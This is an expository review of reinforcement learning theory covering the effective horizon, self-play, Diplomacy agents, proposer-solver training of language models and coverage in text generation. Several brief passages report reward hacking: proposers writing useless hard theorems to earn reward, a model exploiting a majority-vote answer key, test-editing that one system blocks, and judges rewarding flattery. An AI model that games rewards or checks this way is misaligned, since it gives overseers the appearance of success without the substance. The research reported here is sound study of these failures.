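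Most of this evidence comes from programs that seek novelty, and a feature that causes one program to fail may not hinder another. The catalogue also doesn't show how to combine the nine features to predict success in a new environment.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a single number that could make such a forecast. They started from a puzzle about the worst case. Suppose an environment offers A actions at each of T steps and always responds in the same way to the same actions. There are A^T possible sequences. If only one of them earns a reward, a program has to try about half of them for an even chance of finding it, which takes this many steps:

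$$T\left\lceil \frac{A^T}{2} \right\rceil$$

For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game with three actions, this comes to about 10²⁵ steps. PPO and DQN both solve it in under 1.5 million.

To find out why real environments are so much easier, the researchers built a data set called BRIDGE. It contains 155 environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the video games in the Procgen benchmark and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors and keys. For each one, a program visited every situation a player could reach and recorded the result and reward of every action. Some of the tables had tens of millions of entries. From each table, the researchers could calculate the best possible policy and check whether PPO or DQN found it within five million steps.

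They also calculated how good each action would be for a player who took it and then moved at random until the end of the episode. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest such value turned out to be the best possible policy. PPO did much better in those environments:

| Are the best actions for a random player also the best overall? | PPO found a best policy | PPO failed | Success rate |
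|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 77% |
| No | 15 | 36 | 29% |

In some environments, a program can learn what to do from very poor play. Tesauro had earlier made a related point about the simple things a program learns first in backgammon.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It chooses one action at a time:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
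2. For each sequence, play m episodes. In each episode, repeat the actions already chosen, follow the sequence, and then move at random to the end. Average the total reward.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average and keep its first action.
4. Go on to the next step and repeat until all T actions are chosen.

GORP makes T choices, tries A^k sequences for each, and plays m episodes of T steps per sequence. The total number of steps is therefore

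$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k+\log_A m}$$

The effective horizon, H, is the exponent on the right, with k chosen to make it as small as possible:

$$H = \min_k\,\left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

Here m_k is the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding a best policy. H is roughly the number of steps a program must search exhaustively if it uses random play to evaluate what comes after them.

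An environment with 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps has about a million possible action sequences, and the worst case needs about 5.2 million steps. Suppose GORP can succeed by looking two steps ahead and playing 16 episodes for each of the 16 two-step sequences. Each choice then takes 256 episodes, so ten choices take 2,560 episodes, or 25,600 steps. The effective horizon is 2 + log₄ 16 = 4. If the episode grew to 20 steps and the effective horizon stayed at 4, GORP would need about 100,000 steps, while the worst case would rise to about 11 trillion.

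Looking ahead doesn't help if only one of the million sequences earns a reward. Even after the right first two actions, a random player has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting the other eight right. GORP would need about 50,000 episodes for each two-action sequence, which puts the effective horizon at about 9.8, almost the full ten steps.

In practice nobody knows m_k in advance, but the researchers proved an upper limit for environments whose rewards are never negative and where a k-step search is deep enough:

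$$H_k \le k + \max_{t,s,a}\,\log_A \frac{Q_t^k(s,a)\,V_t^*(s)}{\Delta_t^k(s)^2} + \log_A\!\left(6\log(2TA^k)\right)$$

The maximum is taken over the situations s that a best policy can reach at each step t, and over the actions a. Q is the value of an action if the player makes the best choices for the rest of the k steps and moves at random afterwards. V* is the value of the situation under the best possible play, and Δ is the gap in Q between the best action and the next best. Smaller gaps are harder to detect, and halving the gap quadruples the number of episodes the formula gives. For Freeway's first 50 steps, the limit on H is 10.2.

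The measure also distinguishes rare rewards from late ones. If every correct action earns a point immediately, the effective horizon is short. It is just as short if the environment gives all the points at the end of the episode, because playing randomly to the end still shows which first action leads to a higher total. By this measure, giving a single score at the end of a long game makes learning little harder, as long as poor players get different scores for better and worse moves.

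### How well the measure predicts

Among the environments PPO solved, the effective horizon's ranking by training time had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.24 for the worst-case formula, 0.26 for a formula based on the number of situations, and 0.69 for an older measure that ignores any reward beyond a short planning window. DQN's training times had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's, so the effective horizon predicted PPO's training times about as well as running a different learning program did. It also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed in 86% of cases, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes", though the cutoff for this prediction was chosen using the same data.

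*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It studies policies that choose whichever actions tend to lead to success under an existing policy, without accounting for how they will improve on that policy's later choices. The paper argues that deep reinforcement learning behaves roughly like this. In 140 small random environments, such policies tended to be more inconsistent with their own later choices when the effective horizon was longer.

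A useful measure should also predict how changing the reward affects training time. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 new versions of the MiniGrid environments with extra rewards for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. A step away from the goal subtracted as much reward as a step towards it added, so a program could not gain reward by walking back and forth. The correlation between the change in training time their measure predicted and the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. These correlations are only moderate, although the team describes the predictions as accurate. For DQN, the planning-window measure did better, at 0.70.

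They also started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 environments. The Atari policies had been trained to imitate human players, and the Procgen policies had been trained on other levels. To predict how this would change training time, the researchers had GORP finish its episodes with the pretrained policy instead of random moves. They report that the effective horizon predicted the change well. Three of the four rival measures don't take the starting policy into account, and the fourth's predictions were far off.

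This effect can be large. In the example with one rewarded sequence out of a million, suppose the starting policy picks the right action 80% of the time. Once the first two actions are right, it gets the other eight right about one time in six. With 16 episodes per sequence, GORP would then find the whole solution more than nine times in ten. The environment and its reward haven't changed, so whether a reward is reachable depends on the learner as well as the environment.

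### Random environments

In all 155 environments, the same actions always lead to the same result, so a program can succeed by memorising a sequence. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) removed this shortcut by giving every action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. GORP then solved only 26 environments, because it could no longer return to the same situation to compare actions.

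Its replacement, SQIRL, also explores at random but trains a neural network to estimate the value of actions in situations it may never see twice. SQIRL solved 69 environments, DQN 76 and PPO 96. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. In six full-length Atari games, it beat both in three and did worse than both in two.

In more than half of the randomised environments, choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random still achieved at least 95% of the best possible result. The original finding therefore didn't depend on the environments being perfectly predictable. SQIRL had an advantage in these comparisons because the researchers tuned its search depth and number of episodes separately for each environment.

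The evidence has other limits. The episodes in BRIDGE last only 10 to 200 steps, because longer ones would have made the tables too large. Montezuma's Revenge is limited to 15 steps, barely enough to earn a reward. Several entries are the same game cut off at different lengths, so the 155 environments provide fewer than 155 independent tests. Nearly all are single-player tasks, so they provide little evidence about matched opponents. All of them have a known score and take little compute to run, so the study can't show how much those properties matter.

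### Changing the horizon directly

An effective horizon can't be calculated this way for a physical robot or a language model, because nobody can list every situation it might meet. Researchers can still shorten a task and see whether learning improves. *Policy Decorator* (2024) did this with a simulated robot that had to turn on a tap. The robot started with a policy that imitated demonstrations, and none of the standard ways of improving it with reinforcement learning ever succeeded. The researchers then let the original policy carry out the first part of each episode and trained only on the rest. Handing over after 100 steps helped a great deal, and doing so after 120 raised the success rate to 100%. This is only one task, but the robot, reward and starting policy stayed the same throughout, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between different games.

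Long tasks can also be difficult for a reason the effective horizon doesn't capture. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) points out that even given the exact value of every action, a network would still have to learn which action suits each situation, and this can become more complicated as the goal gets further away. The paper's remedy is to use one policy to choose intermediate goals and another to reach them.

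*h1* (2025) analyses a similar problem for language models that must complete a chain of steps and are rewarded only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a chain of five about 59% of the time, but a chain of fifty only about 0.5% of the time. The paper therefore proposes training on short chains first and lengthening them as the model improves. In its analysis, short chains make the model more reliable at single steps but cannot teach it to handle the longer context that builds up later in a chain, so training must eventually reach the full length.

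## When does playing against oneself teach something?

Pollack and Blair's backgammon program learned best from an opponent as strong as itself. The variance of the results helps to explain why. If a player wins with probability p, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even match and about 0.01 for a player who wins 99% of the time. Policy-gradient methods learn from differences between results, so they learn very little from a hundred games with 99 wins and one loss.

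In a fair game, a copy of the learner is an even match at every level of skill. When the learner finds a better move, the copy soon plays it too, and the learner has to find a way to counter it. Nobody has to write harder problems or look for stronger opponents. But an even match only ensures that the results vary. In some games, a program can keep beating its copies without getting better against other opponents.

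### The minimax theorem

The best case for self-play is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with a finite number of strategies has a value, v:

$$\max_x \min_y\; x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; \min_y \max_x\; x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; v$$

A strategy is a complete plan for the game, and A is a table of the first player's winnings for each pair of strategies. The players pick their strategies at random, with probabilities x and y. The left side is the highest average winnings the first player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows x and chooses the best reply. The middle is the lowest limit the second player can guarantee on the first player's average winnings. According to the theorem, the two are equal.

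A pair of policies that achieves this value is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing policy alone. A player who uses an equilibrium policy averages at least v against any opponent, including one they have never met. In a balanced game v is zero, so no opponent can beat that player on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. This only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, so an equilibrium policy may fail to exploit weak opponents.

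*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that well-designed self-play converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. With enough computing power and memory, it could solve any finite game of this kind without any data from human games.

### Going round in circles

The simplest kind of self-play, in which a program trains only against its latest version, does not have this property. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again.

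One cure is to train against the average of all past versions, a method called fictitious play. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a history of one rock is paper. Once the history contains one rock and three papers, the best reply is scissors, and no other move does better until the history contains more than five scissors. The runs of each move keep getting longer, but each move's share of the history approaches a third. The average policy therefore converges, although the latest policy may still be pure rock.

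*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a related method called regret matching, which makes an option more likely the more the player would have gained by choosing it in the past. This method can converge slowly. In the worst case, halving the amount an opponent could still gain takes about four times as many rounds.

Another solution is to train against a whole population of different opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's league. How large the population must be depends on how many cycles the game has in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first.

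### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy can be pictured as a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest among mediocre strategies, where many styles counter one another, and narrows again towards the best play.

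The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones on one half of the board to encode an identity number of about 1,000 bits. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a fixed table and play to the result it lists. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. No sensible player would do this, so the proof establishes that such cycles exist but not that a learner would get caught in one.

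One experiment tested the effect of population size more directly. For most of its nine games, the researchers created about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random numbers of standard search programs, and included some that tried to lose. They recorded how each player did against every other. A simulated learner began with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the population on average.

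Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the learner nearly always reached the strongest players. Two artificial games were exceptions. In the "Disc game", which consists entirely of cycles, no population was large enough. In the "Elo game", where a stronger player always beats a weaker one, a population of one (ordinary self-play) was enough.

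The learner in this experiment chose from a fixed list of players, whereas a neural network in training can produce new strategies. The result still gives a plausible reason why self-play needs fewer additions in some games than in others. It also suggests that a good starting policy helps, because training then begins at a higher skill level, where fewer strategies beat one another in cycles. However, AlphaStar started by imitating human games, and its designers still built a league of opponents for it.

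### KnightCap

Self-play can also fail in a two-player zero-sum game because the program encounters too little variety. KnightCap, a chess program from the 1990s, looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver gave the pieces standard values and set every other weight to zero. They let the program play people and other programs on an internet chess server, and adjusted the weights with a version of the temporal-difference method. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master, in 308 games over three days.

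They then repeated the training with self-play. After 600 games, the new version scored only 11% in a 100-game match against the version trained online. The self-play games were too similar to one another, a problem Tesauro had foreseen for games without dice, and they differed from the games people play. Stronger online opponents forced KnightCap into positions it misjudged, which gave it errors to correct. It also had evenly matched opponents online, because most people on the server preferred to play someone near their own rating.

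This is weak evidence against self-play in general, because AlphaZero later mastered chess that way with the help of added noise. KnightCap's starting weights also made a large difference. When Baxter and colleagues started every weight at the value of a pawn, more than 1,000 online games raised its rating only from about 1250 to 1550.

### Diplomacy

With more than two players, self-play can fail even if the program has plenty of variety and computing power. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so players need allies. The "no-press" version forbids conversation, so players have to infer one another's plans from their moves.

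Researchers at Facebook trained a program called DORA to play the board game Diplomacy, starting from random play and using no human games or added rewards. They first tested it in a two-player version, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players of this version, DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But a program trained only to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games. DORA was therefore above human level but far from an equilibrium.

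The team put one program in the seven-player game with six copies of another. Equal players would each average a seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, had learned from human games.

| One player | Six opponents | Average score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
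| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Similar training, started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Similar training, started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did well when playing among copies of itself but badly among other agents, even those trained by the same method. Each training run had apparently produced its own conventions about who supports whom. The game is still zero-sum, because the seven scores always add up to the same total, but two players can gain together at the expense of a third, and the minimax guarantee doesn't cover that.

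Meta, as Facebook's parent company had become, then built Diplodocus, which learns by self-play but tries to maximise a modified reward:

$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here u is player i's expected score when it follows policy π_i and the others follow π_−i. The policy τ imitates human players, D_KL measures how far π_i has moved from it, and λ sets the size of the penalty. RLHF commonly uses the same kind of penalty. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, ranking first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Each program played only 50 games, too few to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA was large.

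The full game of Diplomacy adds private conversation. CICERO, which Meta entered in an online league in 2022, combined a language model with a planner. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained the language model to imitate nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). On each turn, the planner predicted what the other players would do and chose moves for CICERO and for the player it was addressing. The language model then wrote a message to fit those moves, and filters removed many nonsensical or damaging messages. Over 40 games, CICERO's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%.

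Self-play trained only CICERO's judgement of moves and positions, again with a penalty for straying from human play. CICERO learned its language from people. Simulating whole conversations during reinforcement learning would have taken an enormous amount of computation, and in earlier negotiation experiments self-play had produced programs that succeeded at the task but used language nobody could interpret.

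### Proposers and solvers

Language models can play ordinary two-player games against themselves, as in the SPIRAL project, but a different arrangement has become common. A proposer writes problems and a solver tries to solve them, and one model often does both jobs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used short Python programs as the problems. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model reads some of its earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input. The one example it starts from is a program that returns its input unchanged.
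2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output completes the task.
3. The model, now as solver, sees part of the task and has to work out the rest.
4. Python checks the answer, and a correct one earns a reward of 1.
5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
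6. A policy-gradient update trains the same network on both jobs.

Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first item, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 3]. One task for the solver is to predict the output from the program and input. Another is to find an input that produces [1, 3]. Any input that does so when the program runs in Python counts as correct, such as [3, 1, 7]. A third task is to write the program from examples and a short description.

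If s is the solver's success rate over several attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer, which writes the tasks, earns 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts and nothing for an impossible one. The formula therefore gives the most reward for tasks the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The game is also not zero-sum, because a proposer rewarded simply for the solver's failures could write impossible tasks. The minimax theorem therefore does not guarantee that the process will produce a good result.

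In the experiments, self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-selected examples, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the training tasks did not directly include, though some models trained on human-written mathematics problems still did better there. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The training used almost no outside examples, but pretraining had already taught the model to write Python.

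Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, object that a model cannot learn much about the world this way. A person alone with a Python interpreter could master Python but would not discover what real software contains. Their system therefore starts from real codebases. In one role, the model creates a bug by removing code or undoing past changes, and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. In the other role, it sees the missing tests and has to repair the code. The system then restores the original test files, so the model cannot pass by editing them, and the repair succeeds if all the tests pass.

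The model trained through self-play gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written issues and tests. Without detailed instructions, the proposer mostly made trivial one-line bugs, and the solver learned less from them.

When Wei and colleagues removed the solver's success rate from the proposer's reward, the results hardly changed, which is some evidence against the idea that matched difficulty drives the learning. They suspect that a success rate based on a few attempts is too noisy to guide the proposer. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs gave worse results, so a changing supply of problems seems to have helped even without a reward for difficulty.

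### Do the gains continue?

Studies from 2026 suggest that the gains from self-play level off or reverse unless something keeps the proposed problems useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier projects had. They used 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proposer wrote easier theorems related to the unsolved ones. When its reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it increasingly wrote convoluted statements that were hard enough to earn reward but of little use. Late in training, more than 80% of them had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or".

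To fix this, the researchers added a third role, the Guide, in which a copy of the original model scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty. Progress still levels off, but fitted curves suggest that the method would eventually solve 7% more of the theorems than reinforcement learning alone. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of them than a model almost a hundred times larger could prove in four attempts at each. The smaller model had trained on those same theorems, with eight attempts at each in every round, so this doesn't show that it is better at proving theorems in general.

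Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that choosing which problems to admit to training matters more than the reward. With a strict filter on proposed tasks, training stayed stable under every reward they tried, including one that only measured whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. Without the filter, none of them prevented collapse. A filter may keep training stable without making the model much better, so training still needs a reliable check on answers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that used the majority vote among a model's own answers as the answer key. Performance rose at first, but with longer training the model learned to exploit the vote and then collapsed suddenly.

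### Conversation has no loser

Python, a test suite and the Lean checker can all verify whether a solver succeeded. Conversations usually have no such check. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a letter to their landlord, the person and the chatbot succeed or fail together. A second copy of the chatbot lacks information about what the person needs and how the landlord will react. It probably also makes the same mistakes as the first, so both copies could rate an ineffective letter highly.

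Training with copies of itself also gives a model no incentive to keep speaking in a way people understand. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that programs trained from scratch to cooperate by exchanging messages would almost certainly not end up using English. A pretrained language model starts with English, but rewarding it for cooperating with its copies wouldn't by itself preserve that English. Conversations can also lose their variety. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that long conversations between language models drift towards the same patterns whatever the original topic.

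Developers can turn writing into a zero-sum contest by having a judge choose the better of two answers. The minimax theorem then applies, and self-play can aim for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. But the judge decides what counts as winning, so if it tends to choose long or flattering answers, an equilibrium policy will produce them.

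## How does generating text compare with playing a game?

A language model writing an answer goes through much the same loop as a program playing a board game, although a written answer has no winner. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop as a Markov decision process. The first situation is the prompt. An action is one token from the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can write. The environment adds the token to the end of the text, and the longer text is the next situation. The episode ends when the model picks a stop token or reaches a length limit, and the reward normally comes only then.

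### Writing as a series of moves

If the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model picks "Paris", the next situation will be "The capital of France is Paris". Generating text involves no dice, no hidden part of the board and no opponent whose reply might change the position. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, count these known and predictable transitions among the features that distinguish language models from reinforcement learning in general.

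Text generation is also easy to reset. A half-written answer is only text, so a developer can save it and have the model continue from the same point a thousand times. In both respects, writing resembles Go more than backgammon or Dota 2 does.

These advantages last only while the model does nothing but write. If it searches the web or runs code, the next piece of text comes from outside the model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats such a model's environment as uncertain. Restarting may then mean restoring a whole computer system, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

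Zhang and colleagues use an even simpler description for a model that only writes, in which the whole answer is one action and the episode has one step. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, in effect works this way because it gives every token in an answer the same training weight. The choice can affect how well the model writes. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews positively, and discounted the reward so that early tokens received less of it. When they removed the discount, the reviews were about as positive but the language was less natural.

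### More texts than games of Go

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and many newer models have 100,000 or more. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are 10⁵ⁿ possible texts of n tokens. Plaat estimates that chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. There are about as many possible texts of 34 tokens, roughly one long sentence, as there are positions in Go.

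This comparison slightly favours text, because players can reach the same Go position by many routes. In text, each situation is the full record of earlier choices, so there is only one way to reach it. A fairer comparison is with the number of possible Go games. With about 250 moves to choose from at each turn and 150 turns in a game, there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, games.

| | Choices per step | Steps | Possible sequences |
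|---|---|---|---|
| A game of Go | About 250 | About 150 | About 10³⁶⁰ |
| A short paragraph | 100,000 | 72 | 10³⁶⁰ |
| An answer of about 750 words | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
| The longest answer allowed in training R1-Zero | 100,000 | 65,536 | 10³²⁷⁶⁸⁰ |

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of its training and 65,536 after that. Even the lower limit exceeds the number of actions in a game of Dota 2, about 20,000, for which OpenAI had to add rewards during the game. R1-Zero received its reward only at the end of each answer, for a correct answer in the right format.

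Text is harder than Go to learn from scratch mainly because a game of Go between random players still has a winner, while random text is almost never an acceptable answer. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Go also has far too many games to search. Suppose a question has 10⁵⁰ acceptable answers of 20 tokens each, which is very generous. There are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of that length, so a program choosing tokens at random would write an acceptable answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts and, like DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, would have nothing to reinforce.

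### Early attempts with translation

Nobody trains a language model this way, starting from random tokens. Early researchers asked how good a model had to be before reinforcement learning could improve it. Machine translation was a natural place to look because it already had an automatic score, BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one by counting the short runs of words they share.

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a trained translation system. The correct token earned 2 points, any other token among the ten that the system initially rated highest earned 1 point, and the rest earned nothing. A basic policy-gradient method then repeatedly tried tokens and adjusted their probabilities.

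The correct token became the most likely choice within 100,000 steps if it began in second place, but not if it began third or fourth. From any lower position, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. The method learns only from the tokens it tries, and a trained system mostly tries the tokens that are already most likely. Each time one of those tokens earned its point, it became more likely and left even less probability for the correct token.

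In the real translation system, the correct token already ranked first about two-thirds of the time. When it didn't, it ranked fourth or lower in about half the cases, so the simulation suggests that reinforcement learning could do little to fix many of the system's mistakes. Training on BLEU raised the score only from 30.31 to 30.73.

Choshen and colleagues suspected that even these gains had little to do with the reward. In another simulation, every token earned the same point, so there was nothing to learn, yet a single update usually made the system's most likely tokens even more likely. GRPO avoids this fault because it subtracts the average reward, so equal rewards cancel out. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) tested Choshen and colleagues' suspicion by varying how concentrated the system's choices were.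 BLEU improved in ways that greater concentration could not explain, so the system did learn something from the reward.

Ramamurthy and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting policy across seven writing tasks. Their models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), are tiny by today's standards. Reinforcement learning tended to beat further training by imitation when the pretrained model could already do the task fairly well, as with continuing a review or summarising the news. Imitation worked better when the model started very badly, as with describing a highlighted part of a table. Reinforcement learning alone sometimes taught the model to repeat parts of its input. Three of the seven tasks needed a round of imitation first, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning usually gave the best results.

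The team also thought the enormous number of actions made training unstable, so it designed a method that rules out unlikely tokens at each step. On film reviews, this raised the score for positive sentiment only from 0.602 to 0.611, probably because the pretrained model already made most tokens unlikely. In the translation system, the probabilities were spread about as widely as in an even choice among at most 30 tokens, out of more than 30,000.

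### Priors over algorithms

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the learner knows before it starts. Researchers had spent decades on algorithms and usually started the learner from nothing. OpenAI then focused on environments and tried to turn the web and the computer into something like a game. It succeeded at Dota 2 but never came close to building a program that could use a computer, and skills learned in one environment did not carry over to another. Yao argues that the missing part was the priors, and that they came from language pretraining, which had nothing to do with reinforcement learning.

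Pretraining was not enough for every task at first. A GPT-2 model that Yao trained to play text adventure games needed millions of steps to improve at one game and could not transfer what it learned to another. People do better at a new game partly because they can think before they act. A player might reason that a dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help and that one may be inside a locked chest.

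Adding thoughts as actions should hurt a learner that starts from nothing. Yao compares this to choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars. A random choice is worth half a million on average, but if someone adds an endless supply of empty boxes, it is worth nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because they change nothing in the outside world and there is no limit to how many a model could have. A pretrained model can still benefit from them because training on a great deal of human reasoning has taught it which thoughts tend to be useful.

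Yao concludes that the algorithm may be the most trivial part. The essay is a retrospective on the field and reports no experiments, and Yao admits to not fully understanding why reasoning helps. But its central claim fits the translation results, where whether the same algorithm could learn depended on where the right token started.

### Coverage

Foster and colleagues give this dependence a mathematical form. They define the coverage coefficient as

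$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the starting policy and π* is the best policy under the training objective. If the best policy always gives a particular proof and the starting policy gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio is 10,000. The coefficient is roughly how many answers a developer must draw from the starting model to get a good one.

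They then prove a lower limit on T, the number of answers an algorithm must draw from the model during training:

$$T \gtrsim \min\left\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

R_max is the highest possible reward, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The second term appears because a heavy penalty keeps even the best policy close to the starting one, so there is less to find. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the second term is about 485 million, so coverage sets the limit unless it is extremely poor.

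The limit applies to the amount of computation. An algorithm could need far fewer checked answers if it sent only the most informative ones to the checker, but it would still have to generate enough candidates to find them. The proof is for a simplified kind of model, comparable to a network in which only the last layer changes during training.

Resets can soften the limit. Suppose an answer contains 40 decisions, and the starting policy gets each one right half the time. The whole answer will be right about once in a trillion (2⁴⁰) attempts. If a program could work on one decision at a time and knew immediately whether it was right, it would need only about 80 attempts. Foster and colleagues prove that exploring step by step can reduce the number of attempts in this way, under further assumptions about how the value of partial answers behaves. In practice, it is hard to know whether a half-written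 answer is on the right track.

Pretraining was never designed to provide coverage, since it only teaches a model to predict the next token. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study why it does so anyway. They measure coverage by the share of answers in the training data that the model gives far too rarely:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

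Let π be the probability of an answer in the data, and π̂ its probability under the model. If an answer makes up a tenth of the data for a question and the model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio π/π̂ is 100, and the answer counts as missing for any N up to 100. Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for success when the model makes about N attempts and a checker keeps the best.

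Pretraining is usually measured by the average error in predicting text, which can be a poor guide to coverage. Small errors add up over an answer, so longer answers look worse. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the total error grew in proportion to the length of the answer, but coverage did not get worse. Coverage could also decline late in training while the prediction error was still falling, so the model that predicted text best was not always the best starting policy.

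The theory assumes that good answers to the task already appear reasonably often in the pretraining data. That is plausible for school mathematics but less so for a proof that nobody has written, although the proof's individual steps may resemble many existing ones.

### A group of sixteen attempts

GRPO makes the need for coverage easy to calculate. It learns from a question only if the attempts include at least one success and one failure. If the model succeeds with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the chance of a useful group is

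$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The second term is the chance that every attempt succeeds, and the third is the chance that every attempt fails. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, use the same formula to study the effect of group size. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions before every update. If all 32 questions were equally hard, the results would be:

| Chance of success, p | Chance of a useful group | Useful questions out of 32 |
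|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 99.997% | 32 |
| 0.9 | 81.5% | 26 |

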